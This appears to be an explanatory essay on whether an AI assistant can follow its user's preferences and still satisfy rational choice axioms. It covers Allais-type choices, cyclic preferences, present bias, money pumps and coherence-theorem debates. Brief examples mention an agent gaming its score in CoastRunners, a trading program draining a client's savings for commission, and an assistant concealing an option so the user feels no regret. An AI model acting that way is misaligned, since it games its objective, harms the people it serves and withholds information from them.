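# Can an AI Assistant Follow Its User's Preferences and Still Be Rational?

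## What does it mean to follow someone's preferences, and what makes preferences rational?

An AI assistant advises a person, called its principal, or makes decisions on that person's behalf. A principal who gives the assistant instructions directly is also called its user. Designers commonly want the assistant to choose what its principal would choose or says they prefer, which is called preference matching. Rational choice theory, a field in economics and philosophy, sets out conditions that preferences must meet to be consistent with one another. People often violate these conditions, and an assistant that copies their choices will copy the violations too.

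Suppose a user asks an assistant to invest a small windfall for her, and the assistant has a record of two choices she made herself. In the first, she took $2,400 for certain over an investment with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she took a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise in either case. Many people choose as she did. It seems foolish to risk a certain $2,400, but when the likely result is nothing anyway, it seems reasonable to accept a chance one percentage point lower for a bigger prize. Yet if we give each of the three sums a fixed value and weight it by its chance, her two choices can't both have the higher total. If the same two offers come up again, the assistant must either repeat her inconsistency or overrule one of her choices.

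### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that somebody ranks one thing against another. For example, a preference for Cardiff requires ranking it above somewhere else, such as Bangkok, and not just liking it.

Utility is a number that stands for a place in such a ranking. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and used it to explain preferences, until Vilfredo Pareto objected around 1900 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough. Theorists now start with preferences and construct the numbers to reflect them. Someone who maximises utility therefore need not be selfish or after pleasure.

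The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the construction with a choice of holidays, which we can treat as a booking the user has left to her assistant. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, but they don't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, the assistant can ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If she answers three in four, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because the gamble's value is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

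That sum is the gamble's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a gamble L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the numbers would represent the same preferences. For the same reason, the numbers cannot be compared between people. If two travellers give identical answers and only one of them can go to Cardiff, the assistant cannot use their utilities to decide which one should go.

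### The four axioms

All this assumes that the user values a gamble at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences, called the rationality axioms. In the usual notation, A ≼ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ~ B means she finds them equally good, and {pA, (1−p)B} is a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

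| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A | The agent can rank any two options or call them equal | Shown any two holidays, the user can say which is at least as good |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | Rankings carry over along a chain | Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, so Cardiff beats Amsterdam |
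| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B for some p | Some gamble between the worst and the best option is exactly as good as the middle one | A three-in-four chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is as good as Bangkok |
| Independence | A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}, for any C and any p above 0 | A part that two gambles share makes no difference to their ranking | If Bangkok beats Amsterdam, a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff beats one between Amsterdam and Cardiff |

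Completeness and continuity are stronger requirements than they look. Completeness requires a person to have an answer even to whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough probability of death to gain $10. Most people reject that when they hear it, though they would take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

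Independence is the axiom that the investor breaks. Maurice Allais, a French economist, devised choices of this kind in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets hers out as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first decision, tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 whichever option she takes. In the second decision those tickets pay nothing whichever option she takes. Independence tells her to ignore them, and what remains is the same choice twice over: either all of the first 34 tickets pay $2,400, or 33 of them pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. She answered it one way and then the other. In utilities, her first choice requires

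0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0)

and her second requires the opposite inequality. No function u can satisfy both, however much or little she cares about money. This pair of choices is the Allais pattern.

She might reply that the two "nothings" differ, because getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 would bring a regret that the second decision doesn't involve. If the description of the outcome includes the regret, the contradiction goes away. But an inventive enough description can make almost any choices consistent, so the axioms don't constrain choices until someone decides which differences between outcomes count.

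Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem establishes that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof generalises the holiday example. It assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and that gamble's chance of the best outcome becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, each prize in a complicated gamble can be replaced with its equivalent gamble. The rules of probability then reduce the result to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the original gamble's expected utility. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so she ranks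 gambles by their expected utility.

The theorem shows only what follows if someone obeys the axioms. Whether anyone ought to obey them is a separate dispute. The theorem does not imply that the agent has a utility function in mind or calculates anything. It covers gambles with known probabilities, such as lotteries, but the probabilities for most investments are unknown. Leonard Savage extended the approach to those cases in 1954, adding axioms that allow the theorist to derive both a person's utilities and her degrees of belief from her preferences. The theorem also does not limit what the utilities measure. An outcome can include the welfare of strangers, or whether the agent had to lie to bring it about.

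### What people say and what they choose

An assistant can learn its user's preferences from what she says or does. A stated preference is one she expresses in an instruction, a prompt or an answer. A revealed preference is one her choices imply, on the assumption that she chooses what she prefers. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, and most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice but is distinct from it.

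The disagreement affects whether preferences satisfy the axioms. If preferring is just choosing, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to pick will pick something. But if preferring is judging, a person may pick without having ranked the options, and an assistant that records a ranking has then invented it. People's words and actions also differ. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, points out that circumstances can keep people from acting on their values, or force them to trade one value for another. The brief also cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference, so the investor is not unusual.

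Economists can test whether a record of purchases could come from any stable ranking. Someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she finds the first at least as good. The generalised axiom of revealed preference says that if a chain of such purchases leads from basket X to basket Y, she must never buy Y at prices where X would have cost her less. Let X be four teas and one coffee, and Y one tea and four coffees. When tea costs $2 and coffee $1, she buys X for $9 although Y would have cost $6. When the prices swap, she buys Y for $9 although X would have cost $6. These purchases violate the axiom, because each time she pays $3 more for a basket that she rejects when it is the cheaper one. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record fits some utility function that rises with the amount of each good if and only if it passes the test.

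Passing the test is weaker than satisfying all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since the test does not involve independence. The investor could buy her groceries with perfect consistency and still show the Allais pattern. She could also fail the test without being irrational, because it assumes that her tastes stayed the same between purchases, and she may have stopped liking coffee.

Machine learning has adopted much of this framework. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a long critique of preference matching, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it as the dominant approach in the field and trace it to rational choice theory. The field's most common model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, allows for error by making the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × EU(c)). With β at zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always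 picking the best option. For the investor, the gap in expected utility between the two options is the same in both decisions, so if her errors in the two are independent, the model gives her pair of answers a probability of at most one in four. It gives the same probability to the reverse pair, in which she gambles first and then plays safe, so it cannot explain why many people lean in one particular direction.

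Developers train language models on human comparisons in a similar way. Raters look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a numerical reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the choices to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that both methods assume a reward or utility function is a good model of what the raters prefer.

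### What an assistant could follow instead

An assistant could follow something other than preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets and uses the defects of each to introduce the next.

The simplest option is for the assistant to follow the user's instructions. Taken literally, though, instructions can produce results nobody wanted, as they did for King Midas and for the developers who trained an agent to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, where it circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. Following what the user meant by her words avoids this problem, but it takes a good deal of knowledge about language, culture and institutions. Her intentions can also be misinformed, irrational or harmful to others, and an assistant that works faster than she can direct it will face situations about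 which she has not formed any intentions.

Revealed preferences fill that gap with data the assistant can observe. Gabriel doubts that they carry much authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. Some of their preferences concern how other people live, and some are malicious. Deprived people may have learned to want less. Everyday behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in emergencies, which an assistant rarely observes. These problems motivate the fourth target, informed preferences, which are what the user would want if she were rational and informed. They are one version of idealised preferences, those a person would have if better informed, more reflective or more consistent. To follow them, the assistant has to correct the evidence from the user's choices as well as interpret it. But on David Hume's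 view, this correction can't rule out any goal, even self-harm, because full information and sound reasoning are compatible with all of them.

An assistant could instead serve the user's interests, meaning what is objectively good for her, such as health, security, education and relationships. People agree about these more than one might expect, but stealing may be in her interest even though she is not entitled to steal. Finally, the assistant could follow values, doing what it morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours a version of this in which principles let the user direct the assistant within limits. He concedes that this leaves open the hard questions of which principles to adopt and who has the right to choose them.

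Each would have the assistant treat the investor differently. An assistant that follows instructions does what she tells it at the time, and one that follows revealed preferences repeats both of her earlier choices. One that follows informed preferences has to work out which choice she would give up if she noticed that they conflict. The axioms don't help with that, because they show only that the two choices are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. An assistant concerned with her interests might give less weight to either gamble than to whether she has any other savings. One guided by values might well leave the decision to her, since only her own money is at stake.

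### Three questions about rationality

Calling an assistant rational can mean that its own choices are coherent, that it serves a user whose choices are coherent, or that its goals are good. Coherence here means only that the choices satisfy a stated set of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how expected utility theory can accommodate a wide range of ethical views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasize a drawback of this flexibility, which is that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

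Faithfulness to the user's preferences, coherence and good aims can be present or absent in almost any combination. The investor's preferences are incoherent, but there may be nothing wrong with what she wants the money for. An assistant could serve her and still be coherent by adopting one utility function close to her choices, but it would sometimes decide differently than she would, and some such differences are provably unavoidable. A coherent user can have vicious aims, and an assistant that matches her faithfully will be coherent and vicious too. A trading program that maximised its owner's expected commission could satisfy all four axioms on every trade while running down the client's savings.

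## When can an assistant not both match its user and obey the axioms?

If an assistant always chooses as its user would, its choices follow the same pattern as hers. So if no utility function over the things she receives fits her choices, none fits the choices the assistant makes for her. Two or three choices are enough to rule out every such function.

### A certain $3,000 or a chance of $4,000

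Suppose a user chooses $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. On another occasion, she chooses a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If she doesn't win, she gets nothing.

Economists call this the common ratio effect, because both chances of winning have shrunk by the same factor, from 100% to 25% and from 80% to 20%. Ellis and Huang (2026) give the general form in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an experiment in which AI agents choose lotteries on people's behalf. A person chooses between a medium prize M for certain and a higher prize H with probability p, and also between M with probability r and H with probability pr. Under expected utility theory, r can't affect the choice because it multiplies both probabilities, but in practice it often does.

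With the utility of nothing set at 0, taking the certain $3,000 requires

u($3,000) > 0.8u($4,000)

Taking the 20% chance of $4,000 requires 0.2u($4,000) > 0.25u($3,000). If we multiply both sides by four, this becomes

0.8u($4,000) > u($3,000)

No utility function satisfies both conditions, so an assistant that maximizes the expected utility of the money she ends up with must fail to match one of her choices. The shape of its utility function determines which one.

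| Assistant's utility for money | $3,000 for certain, or 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | Choice it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the dollars | 3,000 against 3,200, so it gambles | 750 against 800, so it tries for $4,000 | The certain $3,000 |
| Square root of the dollars | 54.8 against 50.6, so it takes the $3,000 | 13.7 against 12.6, so it tries for $3,000 | The 20% chance of $4,000 |

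The assistant can match both of the user's choices only if u($3,000) is exactly 0.8u($4,000), because it then finds the options equally good both times and can break each tie her way. This fails if she would also take $2,990 for certain over the 80% chance of $4,000. To match that choice, the assistant must value $2,990 at no less than 0.8u($4,000). It then values $3,000 at more than 0.8u($4,000), so it chooses differently from her between the two unlikely prizes.

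Randomising doesn't help either. Suppose the assistant draws a new utility function for each decision, and the one it draws favours the $3,000 with probability q. It matches her with probability q when the $3,000 is certain and 1 − q when both prizes are unlikely, so its average match rate across the two kinds of decision is 50%. The best it can do is always match her on the kind that comes up more often. If 70% of her decisions offer the certain $3,000, an assistant that always favours the $3,000 will match her 70% of the time, and no other expected-utility assistant will do better.

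A user's answer can also depend on when she is asked. Suppose one entrant in four in a prize draw gets to choose between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, planning to take the money gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000. If she sees the plans that way, she will want the assistant to register the gamble before the draw but take the $3,000 if she gets through.

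### Three holidays in a circle

Another user compares holidays two at a time on cost, food and museums, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. Cardiff is the cheapest and Amsterdam the most expensive. Bangkok has the best food and Cardiff the worst. Amsterdam has the best museums and Bangkok the worst. So she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok for its cost and museums, Bangkok to Amsterdam for its cost and food, and Amsterdam to Cardiff for its food and museums.

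Each of these choices is sensible by her rule, but together they violate transitivity. Any transitive ranking without ties puts one city at the top, but she prefers another city to it, so the ranking gets at least that pair wrong. Three of the six rankings miss one pair and the other three miss two. For example, the order Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam misses only her preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff, while the reverse order gets only that preference right. Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem if she would pay a little for each improvement. A ranking can match a larger share of a longer cycle, such as nine of the ten preferences in a cycle of ten options.

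If all three cities are available at once, even an assistant that ignores the axioms and copies her can't tell which one to book, because whichever it books, she would have chosen another over it. Her choices between pairs don't determine what she would pick from all three, so the assistant has to find that out separately.

### Money today or money tomorrow

The last user gives full weight to money she receives today and a weight of 0.9 to money she receives on any later day. Suppose for simplicity that her utility equals the weighted dollars. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, she takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only 0.9 × 110 = 99 to her. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, she chooses the $110, because the options are worth 90 and 99 to her. But once the 30 days have passed, she can have the $100 immediately, and she now prefers it to waiting another day for the $110.

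This is present bias. It occurs because her weights drop once, after today, and then stay level. If each day of delay multiplied the weight by 0.9, adding 30 days to both delays would reduce the value of both payments by the same factor, and she would choose the earlier $100 both times.

On any single day her preferences satisfy all four axioms, since one set of numbers ranks every payment on offer. The conflict arises when the assistant acts for her on more than one day. Today she values $110 on day 31 at 99 and $100 on day 30 at 90, so she prefers the later payment. On day 30 she values the same payments at 99 and 100, so she prefers the earlier one. An assistant with one fixed ranking must disagree with her on one of those days. An assistant that updates its ranking to match hers might pay a $5 fee today to secure the later payment and then swap back on day 30, leaving her with $95 when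 she could have had $100.

The axioms don't determine which of her two selves the assistant should obey. Ngo points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this among the limits of preference matching, because it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change or conflict across contexts. A designer who wants the assistant to be consistent from day to day has to decide whether to prioritize today's plan or the request on day 30.

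### An assistant whose goal is to match

A designer might try to avoid this conflict by giving the assistant a goal about its own choices. Its utility is 1 when it picks what the user would have picked and 0 when it doesn't. When she could have $3,000 for certain, taking the money scores 1 and gambling scores 0. When both prizes are unlikely, trying for the $4,000 scores 1. The assistant now matches her in both cases while maximising expected utility. If it is unsure what she would choose, it picks the option she would most likely choose. Its preferences still satisfy the four axioms, because they depend only on the probability of a match.

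So this assistant is coherent by construction. The outcomes for the user may still be incoherent. Suppose the holidaymaker has a booking for Bangkok and would pay $50 for each change she considers an improvement. The assistant moves her from Bangkok to Cardiff, from Cardiff to Amsterdam and from Amsterdam back to Bangkok. It has matched her three times out of three, and she has the booking she started with and $150 less. No utility function that covered only her destination and her bank balance, and that counted more money as better, could recommend all three changes. The conflict has moved from the assistant's goals to the outcomes she gets. (Whether a loss like this proves her irrational is a further question.)

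Another problem with scoring every match as 1 is that a wrong coffee order counts as much as a wrong mortgage. The designer could weight each mismatch by how much it matters to the user. But the usual measure of that is the user's utility function, and a user who violates the axioms doesn't have one, so the designer needs another measure.

Any system's behaviour can be described as coherent. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of actions a system performs and 0 to every other sequence, the system maximises expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who credit the point to Shah, Ngo and Bales, observe that this covers even an "agent" that does nothing. They also show how it complicates learning a person's preferences. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more than oranges, or she may have a utility function that values precisely that series of purchases.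 Both explanations fit what she bought, but only the first helps predict what she will buy next.

Anyone who knows the user well can use the assistant's goal of matching her to predict what it will do. But that prediction comes entirely from knowledge of her choices, not from the assistant's coherence.

A designer could try to make coherence rule out some choices by restricting what counts as an outcome. Ngo considers a traveller who, like the holidaymaker, pays $50 for each leg of a circle, from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. If an outcome is the entire history of the world, the traveller may prefer histories that contain a round trip, and no observed choices can be incoherent. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the traveller seems to have paid $150 to end up where they started.

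That restriction rules out some reasonable goals. Somebody might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at a single moment may not show whether that has happened. Similarly, a user's final bank balance doesn't show whether the assistant matched her, because it doesn't show which options she had or what she would have picked. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because by then the traveller is a little older and has new memories. To call the trip incoherent, we have to group states by the features that people care about, and the axioms don't determine how. Ngo has since lost confidence in these two definitions of an outcome but stands by the broad argument.

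*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but contends that it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Training might provide such a connection. If developers score an assistant partly on how much money its users have left, training will penalise series of paid trades that end where they began, and the assistant will probably become more coherent about money. This coherence would come from the developers' choice of what to score, which the theorem doesn't specify.

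### Redescribing the outcomes

A designer could instead keep the assistant's attention on what the user gets and describe it in more detail. The user who took the certain $3,000 could appeal to regret, as the investor could, and we can calculate how strong that regret would have to be. Let utility equal dollars, except that getting nothing after refusing a certain $3,000 feels like losing k dollars. The 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth

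0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2k = 3,200 − 0.2k

which is less than 3,000 whenever k is above 1,000. If she feels no such regret when both prizes are unlikely, she still prefers the 20% chance of $4,000, by 800 to 750. An expected-utility assistant can therefore match both of her choices if the regret is as bad for her as losing more than $1,000. Valuing certainty itself would work too, if the peace of mind that comes with a guaranteed $3,000 is worth more than $200 to her.

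Sometimes a redescription is obviously correct. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when offered only the small and middle-sized slices, she takes the small one. She is being polite by never taking the largest slice available, so her preference between those two slices only seems to reverse. An assistant that records only the size of each slice will get her preferences wrong.

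Regret is a more doubtful case. Baccelli and Mongin object that people who explain Allais's choices by regret apply it to only some of the outcomes. A user who takes the certain $3,000 and then learns that the gamble would have paid $4,000 also has something to regret. If she always learns the gamble's result, and this regret is equivalent to losing s dollars, the certain option is worth only 3,000 − 0.8s. For regret to explain her choice, her regret at gambling and winning nothing must then exceed 1,000 + 4s, or $1,400 if s is $100. Baccelli and Mongin also try to build the explanation on existing theories of regret and disappointment. They find that the result can preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

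Counting regret as part of the outcome can also change what the assistant ought to do. Suppose the user feels regret only if she knows what she turned down. The assistant could take the 80% chance of $4,000 and never mention the certain $3,000. With no regret to subtract, the gamble is worth 3,200, so this maximises her utility with regret included. But regret was included to explain why she would choose the certain $3,000.

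The larger problem is that redescription can remove the other users' violations just as easily. If we treat "Cardiff when the alternative was Bangkok" and "Cardiff when the alternative was Amsterdam" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other cities, the holidaymaker's three choices involve six outcomes with none in common, so transitivity doesn't apply. For the present-biased user, "$100 on the day I choose" and "$100 a month after I choose" can also count as different outcomes. Under such redescriptions, the axioms permit the user's choices only because they no longer constrain them. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that, without constraints on how we interpret consequences, the theory becomes empty, both as a description of choice and as a standard for it.

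The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Politeness about cake would presumably be such a difference, but not the mere fact that Amsterdam was the other holiday on offer. To use this rule, though, we must first judge what it is rational to care about, which the axioms leave open. Baccelli and Mongin also endorse the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a reason which could justify someone's choices may not be the reason she had. Dreier suggests asking her. Baccelli and Mongin think this works for simple cases like the cake, but doubt that a person making Allais's choices could say whether she draws the distinction the theorist needs.

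The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Broome's rule because people can have preferences that they rationally shouldn't. Suppose reason requires indifference between two outcomes and the user prefers one of them anyway. An assistant that follows Broome's rule will treat the two as the same outcome, so it can't represent her preference or reliably match it. To match her, the assistant needs every distinction she makes, but a test of whether she is rational has to use fewer, because otherwise everyone would pass.

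The designer can at least make a redescription testable by fixing the list of outcomes before seeing the choices it has to explain. Suppose the user estimates in advance that her regret would feel like losing $1,200. The gamble is then worth $3,200 − $240 = $2,960, so if the regret stays the same, she should switch to the gamble once the certain sum falls below $2,960. If she still takes a certain $2,800, regret of that size doesn't explain her choice.

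### What perfect matching allows

Suppose the designer has fixed the outcomes and the assistant matches its user in every decision she could face. Its choices then maximise some expected utility if and only if hers do. When money is the only outcome that counts, the choices of the user who took the certain $3,000 don't maximise any expected utility, so an assistant with a single utility function for her money has to overrule her. The present-biased user's choices on any one day do maximise some expected utility, so an assistant can match her perfectly that day, but it can't match her on both days without changing its utility function in between.

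An assistant that matches its user perfectly can always have matching as a coherent goal, whoever the user is. But that goal doesn't protect her from paying $150 to keep the same holiday. With perfect matching, the outcomes for the user are coherent only if her own choices were already coherent.

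## Must a rational agent obey the axioms?

The holidaymaker who spent $150 and ended up with her original booking was caught in a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that is certain to leave it worse off. Philosophers and economists use losses like hers to argue that any rational agent must obey the axioms. The argument works better for some axioms than for others, and it depends on assumptions about how a rational agent should handle a sequence of choices.

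### Paying a dollar to stay put

She could have avoided the loss by looking ahead. Suppose she has a booking for Cardiff and an agency charges $1 per swap. The agency tells her it will offer to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, then Amsterdam for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and will stop as soon as she refuses. She still prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, each by more than a few dollars. She knows she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would take her back to Cardiff with $3 less. She would rather have Amsterdam with $1 less, so she makes the first swap and then stops. It is not irrational for her to have paid $1 for a holiday she prefers to the one she had.

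*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the four axioms, therefore uses a different sequence of offers, one that works on people who do look ahead. In a version with a $1 fee, she again starts with Cardiff and knows all three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the sequence.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep Cardiff and hear no more offers | Cardiff, $1 poorer | Bangkok, $1 poorer, because she would accept offer 2 | Accepts |
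| 2. Swap Cardiff for Bangkok for $1 | Bangkok, $1 poorer | Amsterdam, $1 poorer, because she would accept offer 3 | Would accept |
| 3. Swap Cardiff for Amsterdam for $1 | Amsterdam, $1 poorer | Cardiff | Would accept |

Working up from the last row, she finds that she would end up in Bangkok if she refused the first offer. She prefers Cardiff, so she pays $1 for it, even though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in price don't alter her preferences, she pays more than $1,000,000 in a longer version of the sequence.

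If an assistant that aims to match the user's preferences trades for her, it pays the agency from her account and loses nothing itself. The money pump is therefore no reason to call this assistant irrational by its own standards, but it is a reason for a designer who cares about the user's money not to let the assistant copy her cyclic preferences.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson needs several assumptions to conclude from the lost dollar that her preferences are irrational. The first is that a rational agent never knowingly pays for something it could keep for free. The second is that if it prefers one thing to another, it will pay at least a small amount to get the one it prefers. The third is that it predicts its later choices and takes them into account. The fourth is that what it is rational to choose at any step depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach, not on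 what it has already turned down. Gustafsson calls this last assumption decision-tree separability, and most of the disputes below are about it.

Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which the agent would pay, not an actual exploiter. The agent must know the whole sequence of offers beforehand, since losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson also avoids requiring an agent who has just made a mistake to trust that she will choose well from then on, which seems unreasonable. Accepting the first offer in the sequence above ends it, so she has to trust only those later choices that she could reach without a mistake.

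His arguments for the four axioms need different additions to this list.

| Axiom | How someone who violates it loses | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She pays to avoid a choice that might leave her with a worse version of something she could have had | A principle of caution about choices between options she can't rank |
| Transitivity | Her preferences generate a strict cycle, and she pays as the holidaymaker does | Completeness, and either a limited form of transitivity or a principle about gambles |
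| Independence | She pays before a chance event to avoid trades she would make after it | Completeness, transitivity and a principle about gambles, though some violations need less |
| Continuity | She pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds | The other three axioms, and a stronger ban on being exploited |

Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only almost a money pump. Someone who refuses any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar will pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk as a one-in-a-million risk. An exploiter can make the risk as small as he likes, but she always gets something for her money, so her loss is never quite certain. Gustafsson also points to a rule for ranking gambles that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms and never leads to a sure loss. Exploitation arguments therefore support continuity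 less strongly than they support the other axioms.

### Completeness

A user with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. If she thought they were equally good, an extra $1 of salary in Leeds would make her prefer that job. If she still prefers neither, she has a preferential gap between the jobs, and her preferences are incomplete.

Suppose a recruiter lets her exchange the Leeds job for the Lisbon job, and then the Lisbon job for the Leeds job at a salary $1 lower. She has no preference against either exchange, so she might accept both and end up with a worse version of the job she had. But she can also stop at Lisbon without going against any preference.

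The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that she never take an option worse than one she has already turned down, a rule that would always stop her in time. Having given up the Leeds job, she would refuse the same job at $1 less. Gustafsson objects that the original Leeds offer is gone by the second exchange, so it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect her choice. If taking the worse Leeds job isn't a mistake at that point, the mistake must have been the first exchange. He concludes that she should avoid any step that might leave her with a worse version of what she could have had, unless it might also lead to something she prefers.

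He then turns this caution against her. She holds the Leeds job and will receive four offers in order:

1. Pay $1 to keep Leeds and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2 to keep Leeds and hear no more offers.
3. Switch to Lisbon for nothing.
4. Switch to Lisbon for $1, or keep Leeds for nothing.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third therefore risks paying $1 for the Lisbon job when she could have had it for nothing, with no chance of an outcome she prefers, so, being cautious, she accepts. This means that at the second offer she is in effect choosing between Leeds with $2 less and Lisbon, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for Leeds when she could have paid $1, again with no chance of an outcome she prefers, so she accepts and pays $1 to keep a job that was already hers.

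Under Thornley's rule she pays nothing. She can refuse the first offer, and the rule then forbids her to pay $2 for what she declined at $1. If she also refuses Lisbon when it is free, the rule forbids her to pay $1 for it, so she keeps Leeds. The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she looks ahead. If refusing an offer would leave her with only worse options, she would foresee this and accept the offer.

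Gustafsson discusses a similar suggestion, that someone who is certain she will follow a tie-breaking rule may be irrational to depart from it. He grants that this would block his argument but rejects it because it contradicts separability. So the case for completeness depends on whether a rational agent may take account of the options it has turned down. Thornley's rule is modest in this respect, since it only guides choices that the agent's preferences leave open. However, an assistant needs a record of the options it has refused in order to follow the rule, so one that keeps no record between conversations could still switch from Leeds to Lisbon and back to a worse option in Leeds.

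### Is there a theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's connect axioms with expected utility but don't concern dominated strategies. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss. Dutch book arguments constrain the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies for acting on observations, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments apply to preferences and end in a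 sure loss, but they need unproved assumptions like separability.

One respondent answered with a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and never pays a positive total for a series of switches that returns it to where it started. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand money to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. It also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. The respondent agreed, but replied that any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions and that critics had raised the completeness point before. By the end the two agreed about what the theorems prove, but not about how misleading the earlier claims had been.

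Thornley went further and suggested that if completeness is rejected, the money-pump arguments for the other axioms may fail too, on the grounds that Gustafsson assumes completeness in all of them. He does assume it in his arguments for the full axioms, but not in his arguments against strict cycles and the Allais pattern, so an agent with incomplete preferences would still have to answer those.

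### Preferences with gaps and no sure losses

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) analyzes choice rules like Thornley's mathematically. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel or even permit it to take a sure loss. Under his rule, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given the options still open. It may then follow any of these plans unless another of them was strictly better at an earlier point. In the Leeds and Lisbon case, the rule excludes paying $1 for Lisbon if she could have had Lisbon for nothing earlier.

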